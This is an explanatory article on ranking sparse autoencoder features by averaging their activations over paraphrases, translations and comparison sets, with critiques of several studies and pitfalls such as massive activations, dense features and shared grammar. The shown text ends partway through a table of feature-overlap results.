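# Averaging feature activations across paraphrases to find the features for a concept, and how the method misleads

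## How averaging over paraphrases picks out features

A large language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning a person could name. To find units with clearer meanings, researchers in recent years have most often used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They call these directions features. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular bridge, a country or a kind of mistake in computer code.

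An SAE may have millions of unlabeled features, so anyone who wants the features for a concept such as apology has to search for them. A common method is to collect many sentences that express the concept in different words, run them through the model, average each feature's activation over the sentences, and keep the features whose average is unusually high. The wording varies while the meaning stays the same, so the average should pick out features for the meaning. It can also pick out features for a recurring word or anything else the sentences share, and small decisions about how to average can change which features rank highest.

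### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it computes an internal state for each token t of text x, a vector written h(x, t). This vector has 768 entries in the small model GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. The state depends only on the token and the tokens before it, so the state at "bank" in "the bank of the river" cannot reflect the word "river".

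The SAE has two halves. Its encoder turns the internal state into one activation per feature:

fᵢ(x, t) = max(0, wᵢ · h(x, t) + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector of learned weights and bᵢ a learned offset. The product is large when the state points in the direction that the encoder associates with feature i, and the maximum turns every negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state from the activations:

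ĥ(x, t) = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x, t) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these so as to make two things small together: the squared distance between h and ĥ, and the total amount of activation. The penalty on activation pushes most features to zero at any given token. This is the design that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at the AI company Anthropic for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Other designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations, or apply a threshold. For the purposes of a search they all have the same consequence: a feature's activation is usually zero and never negative.

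Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number that the network computes, from a concept, which is a characteristic that a text has or lacks and that people describe in words. The claim that a feature stands for a concept needs evidence. Often the only evidence at first is an automatic label, a short description that a language model writes from the texts on which the feature is most active.

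### Searching with prompts

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) gives an early account of how to find particular features in a large SAE. Templeton and colleagues mostly started from a single prompt about the subject and looked at which features were most active on a chosen token. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top feature was for the bridge itself, followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and names of landmarks. So even a well-chosen prompt returned features for words along with the feature for the concept. With other prompts, the top features often concerned syntax, punctuation or other incidental details.

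To fix this, they used several prompts and kept only the features active on all of them. They sometimes had Claude write a varied set of prompts on a topic. They often added "negative" prompts too, and discarded features that were also active on those. When the input was a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they used a picture of the singer Taylor Swift as the negative example, which removed features that were active on almost any image.

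This method filters features instead of averaging their activations, and it rules out any feature that fails on even one prompt. It can therefore exclude a feature that does stand for the concept but fails to activate on some texts that express it. (Researchers call how reliably a feature activates on such texts its sensitivity, and Templeton and colleagues reported that they had trouble measuring it.) With averaging, a feature that misses two sentences in ten loses a fifth of its score but remains a candidate.

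The same paper also tested plain averages on a small scale, with discouraging results. It ranked features by their average activation over a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete "John feels". Several of the highest-ranked features fired strongly on the start-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the first word. Among the rest, the top feature was a sensible one, for a need to be alone, but the next two were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". In a prompt about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, the feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked only 70th by activation, although it was among the five features whose removal most affected the answer. An average over one text largely reflects the words in that text, which a set of paraphrases and a comparison set are meant to correct.

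### The procedure

In its usual form the search runs as follows.

1. Write or collect a concept set: sentences that all express the concept and otherwise differ as much as possible.
2. Write or collect a comparison set: sentences that lack the concept and otherwise resemble the concept set.
3. Run both sets through the model and the SAE to get fᵢ(x, t) for every feature at every token, and throw away the first token of each text.
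4. Pool, that is, reduce each feature's activations over a text to a single number pᵢ(x).
5. Average pᵢ(x) over the concept set to get μᵢ⁺, and over the comparison set to get μᵢ⁻.
6. Subtract the second average from the first, and rank the features by the result.

Step 3 needs some explanation. In most current language models, a few tokens have internal states in which a handful of entries are often several orders of magnitude larger than usual. These values are called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama models and Alibaba's open Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the values, which persist through the middle of the network until a block near the end cancels them. They are therefore present in the middle layers, where researchers often attach their SAEs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026)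 summarises earlier work reporting that they occur mainly at the first token or at delimiters and hardly change from text to text.

An SAE must also reconstruct these states, and it uses particular features to do so. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested a standard SAE allowed 64 active features per token. In three models, about 63 of the features active at the affected tokens were partly aligned with the one dominant direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, such features fire almost only at the start of the text, and leaving out the first position cut the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3%.

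Suppose, for example, that a feature has an activation of 600 on the first token and zero on every other token. Its mean over a 13-token sentence is about 46, far higher than a concept feature is likely to reach. Subtracting its mean over the comparison set cancels this only if the two sets have the same average length. If the comparison sentences are 26 tokens long, the feature's mean over them is about 23, so a difference of about 23 remains and the feature ranks first for an unrelated concept.

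Dropping the first token is not always enough. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan still found 99.7% of the variance along the dominant direction afterwards, because outliers also occur at other tokens. A more general precaution is to discard any token whose internal state vector is abnormally long. In the early and middle layers of the Qwen models that Delisle and Tan tested, cut-offs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median length each removed about 0.8% of tokens and almost eliminated the distortion in their measure of reconstruction quality.

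There is another reason to drop the start marker when using *Gemma Scope* (2024), a widely used set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* left start markers, end markers and padding out of its training data, so training did not constrain what the features do on those tokens. But if the software adds no start marker, dropping the first token removes a real word, such as the "Sorry" that opens an apology.

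### Pooling

Number the remaining tokens of a text from 1 to T. The three usual ways of pooling are then:

Mean: pᵢ(x) = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(x, t)

Maximum: pᵢ(x) = maxₜ fᵢ(x, t)

Last token: pᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x, T)

The mean is higher for features that are active on much of the text. If a feature fires on only one token, its mean is half as large in a sentence of 24 tokens as in one of 12. The maximum is the feature's strongest activation on any token, regardless of the text's length or how many tokens activate the feature. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the maximum to turn whole documents into lists of the concepts they contain, using an SAE with 65,536 features on Llama 3.3 70B. This suits the paper's purpose, since a document that mentions a topic once does contain it. The maximum is riskier for a concept that belongs to a sentence as a whole,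 because a single word can produce a high score.

Last-token pooling relies on the final token's state being the only one that can draw on the whole text. It suits short, self-contained strings. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses activations at the last token of each name to find features that separate names the model has learned, such as Harry Potter, from made-up ones, such as Jaime Vasquez. In a full sentence, the last token is usually a full stop. Its state may summarise the sentence or mostly reflect that a sentence has ended. Full stops are also among the delimiters where massive activations can occur.

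### Scores for the ranking

Subtracting the averages is the simplest way to compare the two sets. Four scores are in common use:

- The mean difference, μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻.
- Cohen's d, which is the mean difference divided by sᵢ, the typical spread of pᵢ(x) within the sets. For sets of equal size, sᵢ is the square root of the average of the two variances. A small but steady difference can beat a large erratic one.
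- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC): the probability that a randomly chosen concept sentence has a higher pᵢ(x) than a randomly chosen comparison sentence, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Only the order of the scores matters, so one enormous activation counts for no more than a modest one.
- The difference in firing frequency: the share of concept sentences on which the feature fires at all, minus the same share for the comparison set. Strength plays no part.

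Jiang and colleagues used firing frequency, counting a document only if the feature was active on more than one of its tokens, and tested it on datasets whose differences they already knew. In one test, a model had answered the same questions in different tones, and the top feature for the casual answers was one for slang and informal speech. In another, which used film descriptions sorted by genre, the top feature for action films was one for action plots and dramatic confrontations. A language model graded how closely the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same thing and 0.5 for something related. The average was 0.8 for tone and 0.75 for genre. These scores are decent, but they mean that many of the top features were only related to the true difference.

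AUROC has been tested on the largest scale. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models and had a language model write texts that express them. All the concepts came from automatic labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly stood for it. Those features detected their concepts poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.695 on held-out texts. The researchers then ignored the labels and scored features on 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without, pooling activations by maximum. Picking the feature with the highest AUROC for each concept raised the held-out average to 0.917. Choosing a feature by its behaviour on example texts evidently works much better than trusting its label. The test does not show which form of pooling is better, because the paper describes the pooling of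 the final detection scores as a maximum in one section and as a mean in another.

No single score works best everywhere. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared the mean difference, the difference in firing frequency, a requirement to score well on both, and mutual information (a measure of how much a feature's activation reveals about the model's behaviour). They judged each score by steering, which means adding the selected features' directions to the model's internal state and checking whether the output changed as intended. On a sentiment task with Llama-2-7B, steering succeeded in 65.6% of cases using mutual information and 59.7% using the mean difference. With Gemma-2-2B, the mean difference did better, at 46.9% against 44.4%. They also made 32 variants of a top-100 list by replacing its lower half with random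 picks from ranks 50 to 150, and some of these steered better than the original. A high rank shows only that a feature goes together with the concept in these particular texts.

### Ten apologies

An invented example shows the effect of these choices. It uses ten apologies of 12 tokens each, with the first token already removed, and three features. Feature A fires at 6 on the word "sorry", which occurs once in eight of the ten apologies. Feature B fires at 2 on four tokens of every apology. Feature C fires at 3 on every token of any text. The comparison set is ten neutral sentences of the same length, on which A and B do not fire.

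Under mean pooling, A scores 6/12 = 0.5 in eight sentences and zero in two, which averages to 0.40. B scores 8/12 ≈ 0.67 in every sentence. Under maximum pooling, A scores 6 in eight sentences and zero in two, which averages to 4.8, and B scores 2 in every sentence.

| Feature | Average, mean-pooled | Average, maximum-pooled | Difference in firing frequency | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("sorry") | 0.40 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
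| B (four tokens of every apology) | 0.67 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| C (every token of any text) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Without a comparison set, C ranks first under mean pooling and second under maximum pooling. Subtracting the neutral sentences reduces its score to zero under both. B then ranks first under mean pooling, and A ranks first under maximum pooling. The scores that ignore activation strength rank B first under either pooling. So does Cohen's d, at least when B varies as little as it does here. A has a d of about 2.7 under either pooling, while B has no finite d because its scores have no spread. If B's mean-pooled score varied between apologies with a standard deviation of 0.1, its d would still be above 9. The prompt filter from *Scaling Monosemanticity* would also keep B and reject A, because A does not activate on two of the apologies.

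Feature A fires at 6 on "The accounts were in a sorry state of affairs", which shows that it doesn't respond only to apologies. If eight of the ten comparison sentences used "sorry" in this sense, A's difference would fall to zero under both mean and maximum pooling. Features like A are fairly common in real models, including among features that researchers had proposed as signs of reasoning.

In the example, B fires on four tokens of every apology, but this doesn't establish that B is the apology feature. B might instead fire on first-person accounts of one's own conduct, or on a polite register. Ten apologies are likely to have both, so B's activations would be the same in either case.

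### What the average removes and what it leaves

Averaging weakens whatever varies between the paraphrases. If a feature responds to a word that occurs in only one of N sentences, with activation a on that sentence and zero on the others, its average is a/N. Activations are never negative, so they cannot cancel one another as random errors do, and a strong enough activation can still produce a high average. For example, an activation of 30 on one apology out of ten gives an average of 3.0, well ahead of B under either form of pooling. Checking the firing frequency reveals such cases immediately.

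Using more sentences makes it less likely that a feature will separate the concept sentences from the comparison sentences by chance. A feature that fires on a random half of all texts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all of five concept sentences and none of five comparison sentences. If all 65,536 features of an SAE behaved like this, about 64 would separate the two sets perfectly by luck. With ten sentences in each set, the expected number is below 0.1. Most real features fire far less often, so this calculation overstates the risk, but it is still a reason to hold back some sentences and test the selected features on them.

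Averaging keeps whatever all the paraphrases share, and adding more sentences from the same source doesn't change this. As the concept set grows, μᵢ⁺ approaches feature i's expected score for sentences from that source, rather than for sentences expressing the concept in general. If one person writes all the apologies, or one language model drafts them from one instruction, they may share a length, an opening "I", a tone and a favourite word, and the average keeps all of these along with the meaning.

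*AxBench* suggests how much a shared vocabulary can matter. One of its baselines, a classifier that only counts words and has no access to the model's internal states, reached an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.917 for the selected SAE features. It did so even though the evaluation set included deliberately difficult negatives, texts that use a word related to the concept in another sense, like "sorry" in "a sorry state of affairs". The training texts used to select the features contained no such negatives.

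Only the comparison set can remove features that all the paraphrases share, and it removes only those that are also active on the comparison sentences. For paraphrases of an apology, neutral encyclopaedia sentences remove features for English, prose and full stops, but not those for the first person or politeness. Removing those requires comparison sentences in which someone speaks politely about their own conduct without apologising.

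### Features that are active on most text

Feature C is an exaggerated version of a kind of feature found in real SAEs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of all tokens, which every SAE seems to have. They removed the subspace that these features span from the model's internal states, trained a new SAE on what was left, and found far fewer such features. Removing an equally large set of ordinary features did not have this effect. They conclude that frequently active features track something that is present in the model at most tokens. Some follow a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. Others depend on the part of speech, or promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter.

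Real always-active features are less uniform than C, which makes searching by averages harder. A feature that varies with position will have different averages in short and long sentences, and one that depends on part of speech will have different averages in a set with many verbs and a set with many nouns. Subtracting the averages then leaves a remainder, which may be larger than the score of a modest concept feature.

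Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also describe a stranger kind of feature, which seems to track whatever the current text is about. One pair of these features distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When they steered with pairs like this, they had a language model judge which feature the output matched. The judge could nearly always tell if it saw examples from the same passage, with no more than about 5% of its verdicts "unclear". With examples from other passages, between 53% and 80% were unclear. A search over a few long passages about one subject could easily return a feature like this as the feature for that subject.

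The simplest safeguard is to remove such features before ranking. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), a study of how models represent people and things they know or do not know, excludes every feature that fires on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Any such cut-off will occasionally discard a feature that is both frequent and relevant, but this seems a minor loss when the concept is as specific as an apology.

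### The same subtraction without an SAE

One can also skip the SAE and subtract the internal states themselves. The result is the difference-in-means vector:

v = (mean of h over all tokens of the concept set) − (mean of h over all tokens of the comparison set)

It is closely related to the ranking of features. Every internal state equals its reconstruction plus an error, h = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + e. Averaging this over the tokens of each set and subtracting makes the constant c drop out:

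v = Σᵢ (μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻) dᵢ + (difference in average error)

With mean pooling and sentences of equal length, the mean differences are therefore the amounts of each feature that make up v, apart from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. They can't be interpreted this way with maximum pooling. Averaging the internal states before passing them through the encoder doesn't work either, because the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the order of the two operations changes the result.

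v is a better detector than any single feature. In *AxBench*, its average AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.917 for the best feature per concept. Peng and colleagues give a plausible reason why SAEs do worse on such tasks: a reconstruction contains less information than the original. Someone who only needs to flag apologies therefore has little reason to use an SAE.

The advantage of features is that a researcher can inspect them separately. If "sorry" occurs in most of the apologies and in none of the comparison sentences, then v points partly towards the word and partly towards the meaning, and the researcher can't work out the proportions from v alone. A ranked list has A and B on different lines, so the researcher can look up the texts on which each one fires, see that A fires on the word "sorry", and cross it out.

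## Averaging across English, French and Chinese descriptions of the same class

Paraphrases in one language tend to share words, and translation can remove that overlap. The English word "author" and the Chinese 作者 share no tokens, so a feature that responds only to the English word should be inactive on the Chinese one. A feature that is active on both may well respond to their meaning.

O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on ontologies. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of thing in a domain, called classes, and the relations between them. Author and Paper are examples of classes. Two ontologies of the same domain usually divide it up differently, and researchers have long worked on programs that find which classes correspond. Some ontologies have agreed matches between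 their classes, which can be used to check whether averaged features reflect meaning.

The data come from the conference track of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, which has compared ontology-matching programs since 2004. The track has 16 ontologies with 867 classes, and 174 reference mappings between classes with the same meaning. O'Reilly and colleagues used only the ontologies that have reference mappings.

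### From a class to a set of features

A script first turned each class into English text, in a summary version and a verbose version. In the edas ontology, for example, the summary text for the class Author is "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter and hasRelatedPaper Paper". The verbose text describes an author as a person who writes contributions and nothing else. The Python library googletrans then translated every text into French and simplified Chinese.

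Each text went through the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and the Gemma Scope SAEs for all 26 layers. These SAEs have about 16,400 features, of which 13 to 23 are active on average. For each class, O'Reilly and colleagues combined the English activations aᵢ with the activations bᵢ for one translation:

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 if feature i is active in both languages, and cᵢ = 0 otherwise

They call the result the conceptual average. This rule deletes a feature that is active only in English, whereas an ordinary mean would keep it at half its strength. The rule is essentially the filter that Templeton and colleagues applied to their prompts, followed by an average over the features that pass. It uses no comparison set.

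The last step was to compute the cosine similarity between the feature lists of every pair of classes. The cosine is 1 if two classes have the same features in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. If the features capture meaning, pairs in the reference mappings should have higher cosines than other pairs. The Author classes of edas and another ontology, cmt, have a cosine of 0.84 in the one record that the paper prints.

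### The six correlations

Only 174 of about 95,000 pairs are true matches, so O'Reilly and colleagues drew a random sample of non-matching pairs of the same size. They then calculated the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one of the variables can only be 0 or 1. For two groups of equal size it comes to

r = (m₁ − m₀) / 2s

where m₁ is the average similarity of the matching pairs, m₀ that of the non-matching pairs, and s the standard deviation of all the similarities together. The average correlations were:

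| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Verbose | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With equal groups, r converts to Cohen's d as d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so the rise from 0.09 to 0.39 takes d from about 0.18 to 0.85. If the similarities in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a matching pair has a higher similarity than a non-matching pair about 55% of the time with English alone and 73% of the time with French added. That is a real improvement, but 73% isn't much use for matching, where the right class has to have a higher similarity than every other candidate. The balanced sample also makes the correlation larger. Over all 95,000 pairs, a d of 0.85 would give a correlation of about 0.04.

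The sample is small enough for chance to matter. With 348 pairs, a single weak correlation has a 95% margin of roughly 0.1 either way, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.20 means nothing and French helped with only one of the two kinds of text. The other three gains are too large to put down to this source of error alone. (The pairs are not independent of one another, since the same classes recur in many of them, so the true margin is probably wider.)

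O'Reilly and colleagues treat 0.39 and 0.33 as too close to separate, and so read the table as favouring Chinese over French. They suggest this is because Chinese text has fewer function words, so the average retains less syntax. They also say the result needs validation on more data. In one sentence of their results section, they report a reduction for Chinese with the verbose texts, which contradicts the table.

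### What survives for Author

The verbose texts for the edas class Author show what the rule does to a single class. The English text has 11 distinct active features in the published list and the Chinese text has eight. Three are common to both:

| Feature | English | Chinese | Average | Subject of the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2446 | 57.08 | 21.14 | 39.11 | the token "Sant", in relation to "orum" and "ana" |
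| 5327 | 79.65 | 44.48 | 62.07 | numerical outputs, in relation to technical symbols |
| 6035 | 71.65 | 39.72 | 55.69 | the token "N", in relation to digits |

Everything else disappears, including feature 9967, which at 73.08 was the strongest in the Chinese list.

Feature 6035 appears twice in each original list, with slightly different values, and the published average uses only the second value from each. O'Reilly and colleagues don't explain how they pooled activations over the tokens of a text. A list of a dozen entries is about what a single token would produce, but a single token can't activate the same feature twice, so it is unclear which tokens these values describe.

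None of the three labels has anything to do with authors, people or writing. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't intuitively fit the class's meaning. They still conclude, based on the correlations, that the procedure removes language-specific features and leaves "a purer representation of the core semantics".

The labels may be the wrong ones. For feature 6035, O'Reilly and colleagues link to an entry on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. That entry is for an SAE trained on the attention output of layer 0, the first layer. Attention is the operation by which a model brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. All the labels they quote begin with "attends to", which suggests that they all come from attention SAEs. Gemma Scope has separate SAEs for the attention output and for the internal state after each layer, and feature 6035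 in one is unrelated to feature 6035 in another. If the experiment used attention SAEs, the surviving features in this example come from a point where the model has barely begun to process the text. If it used another kind, the labels describe different features, and nobody has yet checked what the surviving features respond to.

### Averaging or deleting

The conceptual average keeps some features, averaging their activations, and deletes all the others. For Author, it deletes eight of the 11 English features. The correlation could have improved mostly because of the deletions, not the averaging.

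Shared phrasing could explain part of this. Descriptions of different classes contain the phrase "is a SubClassOf", and features for that phrase make all of them look alike, whether or not the classes match. Translation removes the phrase, so the rule deletes its features, and what is left depends more on the names of the classes. If this is the explanation, cutting the phrase out of the English texts would have worked just as well. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the verbose texts should have more of this phrasing, and with English alone they did better than the summaries.

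Several controls could separate the possibilities: deleting the same number of features at random, keeping the English activations of the shared features without averaging them, and averaging without deleting anything. For the method in general, the most informative control would be to replace the translation with a second English wording, which would show whether changing the language does anything that a paraphrase doesn't. O'Reilly and colleagues ran none of these controls, and they did not compare their results with simple matching of class names, which would pair the two Author classes immediately.

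The poor translations add to the uncertainty. In the ontology, "only writes Contribution" means that whatever an author writes is a contribution. The French text instead describes the author as "une sous-classe unique", a unique subclass. The Chinese text translates "subclass" in three different ways, one of them using 阶级, the word for a social class. The French summary printed for Author is about persons and contributions, while the English summary beside it is about presenters and papers. A feature for the meaning may be inactive on such translations, and the rule then deletes it along with the features for English wording. Good translations might therefore give better results than those in the table, but they might also shrink the advantage if part of it comes from having so few features left.

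A later study gives some idea of how much depends on which features are counted. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, also matched ontology classes using SAE features, with the larger Gemma 2 9B and an SAE of 131,072 features. They placed each term after some context from its own ontology, read the activations on the tokens of the term itself, and averaged them over tokens and contexts. Then they multiplied each feature by a weight for rarity,

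log(N / (1 + nᵢ))

where N is the number of terms and nᵢ the number on which feature i is active. A feature that is active on every term gets a weight of zero.

One of the tests, MultiFarm, requires matching a Chinese, Russian or Arabic term with an English term from a different conference ontology. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first.

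| Terms matched with English | Internal states, no SAE | SAE features, plain average | SAE features, weighted by rarity | Internal states, common direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Russian | 0.644 | 0.252 | 0.765 | 0.751 |
| Arabic | 0.595 | 0.225 | 0.722 | 0.702 |

The plain average of SAE features did much worse than the internal states that went into the SAE, but the features did better than those states when weighted by rarity. The features themselves also mattered, because a random set of directions of the same size and sparsity, weighted the same way, scored between 0.425 and 0.542. The last column shows that a much cruder method, removing from the internal states the one direction along which they vary most, did about as well on this test without an SAE.

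Yang and colleagues never required a feature to be active in two languages, so their experiment doesn't settle what produced the earlier gain. It does suggest that removing the right features can matter more than averaging. It also points to a weakness in keeping only shared features. An always-active feature is active in English, French and Chinese, so this rule always keeps it, whereas the rarity weight is designed to suppress it. The three features kept for Author could be of this kind, and checking how many of the other classes activate them would show whether they are.

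With rarity weighting, the features behind a match are often easy to understand. When Yang and colleagues matched a class called trainstation with RailwayStation in another database, two features for railroads and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity. When they compared the unprocessed internal states instead, a class for car engines ranked first and RailwayStation ranked fifth.

### Inserting an average over languages

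Neither of these studies tests whether the model uses what the languages have in common. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tests this by changing the model's whole internal states, without an SAE, and observing the effect on its output.

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a prompt with five French words and their Chinese translations, followed by a sixth French word to translate, such as the one for lemon. They also ran the model on prompts that translate the word for book between five other pairs of languages, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages. They averaged the model's internal states at the last token of the word for book across these five prompts, then replaced the state for lemon with that average from a chosen layer onwards.

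The experiment separates two accounts of how the model stores a concept. Suppose first that the state for concept C in language ℓ is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. Averaging over k languages then gives

z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

and the concept comes through intact, while the parts for the languages blend together. Suppose instead that each language has its own version of the concept, with no common part. The average is then a mixture of unrelated states, and the model should have trouble producing anything sensible from it.

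The model produced the Chinese word for book. As long as the replacement began in roughly the first half of the network, the model gave this word a high probability, higher than when the inserted state came from a single German-to-Italian prompt. Dumas and colleagues used 200 pairs of concepts and found the same improvement in five other models, one with 70 billion parameters. The averaged states also worked when the task was to write a definition. The definitions the model wrote from an average were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it wrote when given the word directly.

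Dumas and colleagues also ran a control close to the one missing from the ontology study. They averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words, and this brought no improvement over a single prompt. They explain that the model may misread a word in one language and read it correctly in others, so averaging over languages works like a majority vote, while five contexts for the same German word repeat the same error. This supports using translations, but it doesn't show that they are better than paraphrases, because all five prompts used the same German word for book, and a set of paraphrases would have varied it.

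Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment on 26 successive training stages of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained mainly on European languages. They used 398 nouns with human translations and had native speakers check the output. Inserting an average over languages again gave translations as good as or better than the model's own for most language pairs, even early in training. But some of the apparent gains were changes of word sense. The French "avocat" means both lawyer and avocado. EuroLLM normally translated it as "avocado", but translated it as "attorney" when the average was inserted, because the other languages have separate words for the two meanings and contributed only the lawyer sense. Similarly, the translation of the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow".

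Averaging across translations mostly helps in finding the features of a concept, because translations can remove an ambiguity that every English paraphrase would share. This only works if the translator has chosen the intended sense. Körner and colleagues had human translations, but a machine translation that turns an ontology class into a social class brings the wrong sense into the average.

They also tried inserting a state from a prompt that only copied an English word. When the model had to answer in English, this at first worked better than the average over languages. When it had to answer in Chinese or Russian, the English state did no better than the average. Averaging over several languages is therefore not always better than using one that the model knows very well. With French and Spanish input, the average was also worse than the model's own translation for the rarest words.

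These experiments used nouns, which are very different from descriptions of ontology classes. Dumas and colleagues used only nouns that one can draw, and they note that the results might differ for more complex concepts or for concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Grammar is shared as well

The conceptual average assumes that syntax is specific to a language and meaning is not, so whatever two languages share must be meaning. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) give good reason to doubt that syntax is language-specific. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages, and looked for features that represent grammatical properties such as plural number, past tense and gender.

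For each property and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the property from the model's internal states, rather than averaging feature activations. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's decision and kept the 32 most influential. For some properties, different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

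The classifiers depended heavily on features shared across languages. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average performance of the classifiers for Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so the classifiers relied mostly on this smaller group.

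Some of these features also control what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama-3-8B translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to an artificial value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely affected the other two properties. For some properties, one feature was not enough. The researchers had to adjust the value for each property and language, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a classifier had no comparable effect on the model's output.

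A feature for plural nouns or the past tense can therefore pass the test of being active in both English and French, although it has nothing to do with what an author is. Fewer such features should pass with Chinese, because it has no grammatical gender and does not inflect verbs for tense. O'Reilly and colleagues likewise suggest that Chinese works better because it has less syntax to share, but their figures show an advantage for Chinese only with the verbose texts. A comparison set of the other class descriptions, in the same two languages, would address the problem more directly, because it would contain most of the same grammar.

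## How many features survive a rewording: a test in English, Russian and Serbian

A translated sentence differs from the original in language, in wording and often in alphabet, so the ontology study couldn't show which of these changes made a feature inactive. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) varies them one at a time and measures how many of a sentence's active features stay active after each change. It also measures how often a feature with a sensible label fails to fire on the same content in another form.

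### Four versions of 300 sentences

The 300 sentences come from FLORES+, a public collection for testing machine translation, and are split about equally among news, textbooks and travel guides. Each sentence is available in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers judged whether each paraphrase made the same claim as the original and read naturally. They rewrote the ones that failed, which were 12 of the 300 in English, 28 in Russian and 88 in Serbian. Karne also paired every sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

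The test includes Serbian because its speakers use both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and a simple program can convert Cyrillic into Latin letter by letter. The two versions have the same words, word order and meaning, but they share almost no tokens apart from punctuation and digits. The Cyrillic version averages 45 tokens, compared with 40 for the Latin version and 26 for the English sentences. If a feature fires on only one of the Serbian versions, neither meaning nor wording can be the reason.

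### How much the feature sets overlap

Karne ran every version through Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and recorded which features were active at the last token. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, and had about 16,000 features each. To compare two sentences, Karne used the Jaccard similarity of their sets of active features, A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of features active on both sentences divided by the number active on at least one. At layer 31, in the middle of the model, a sentence has about 22 active features. If two sentences with 22 each have 17 in common, then 27 are active on at least one of them, and J = 17/27 ≈ 0.63. J therefore looks lower than the share of features that survive. For sets of equal size, that share is

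|A ∩ B| / |A| = 2J / (1 + J)

which here gives 17/22, or 77%.

To isolate script, one compares the two Serbian versions of a sentence. To isolate wording, one compares a sentence with its paraphrase in the same language and alphabet. The design also allows a change of language without a change of alphabet, because Russian shares Cyrillic with one Serbian version and English shares Latin letters with the other. Finally, comparing a sentence with a paraphrase in another language and alphabet changes everything except the meaning. The average similarities over the layers were:

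| What changes | Jaccard similarity | Share of features in common |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, wording and language | 0.39 | 56% |
| Everything, including the meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

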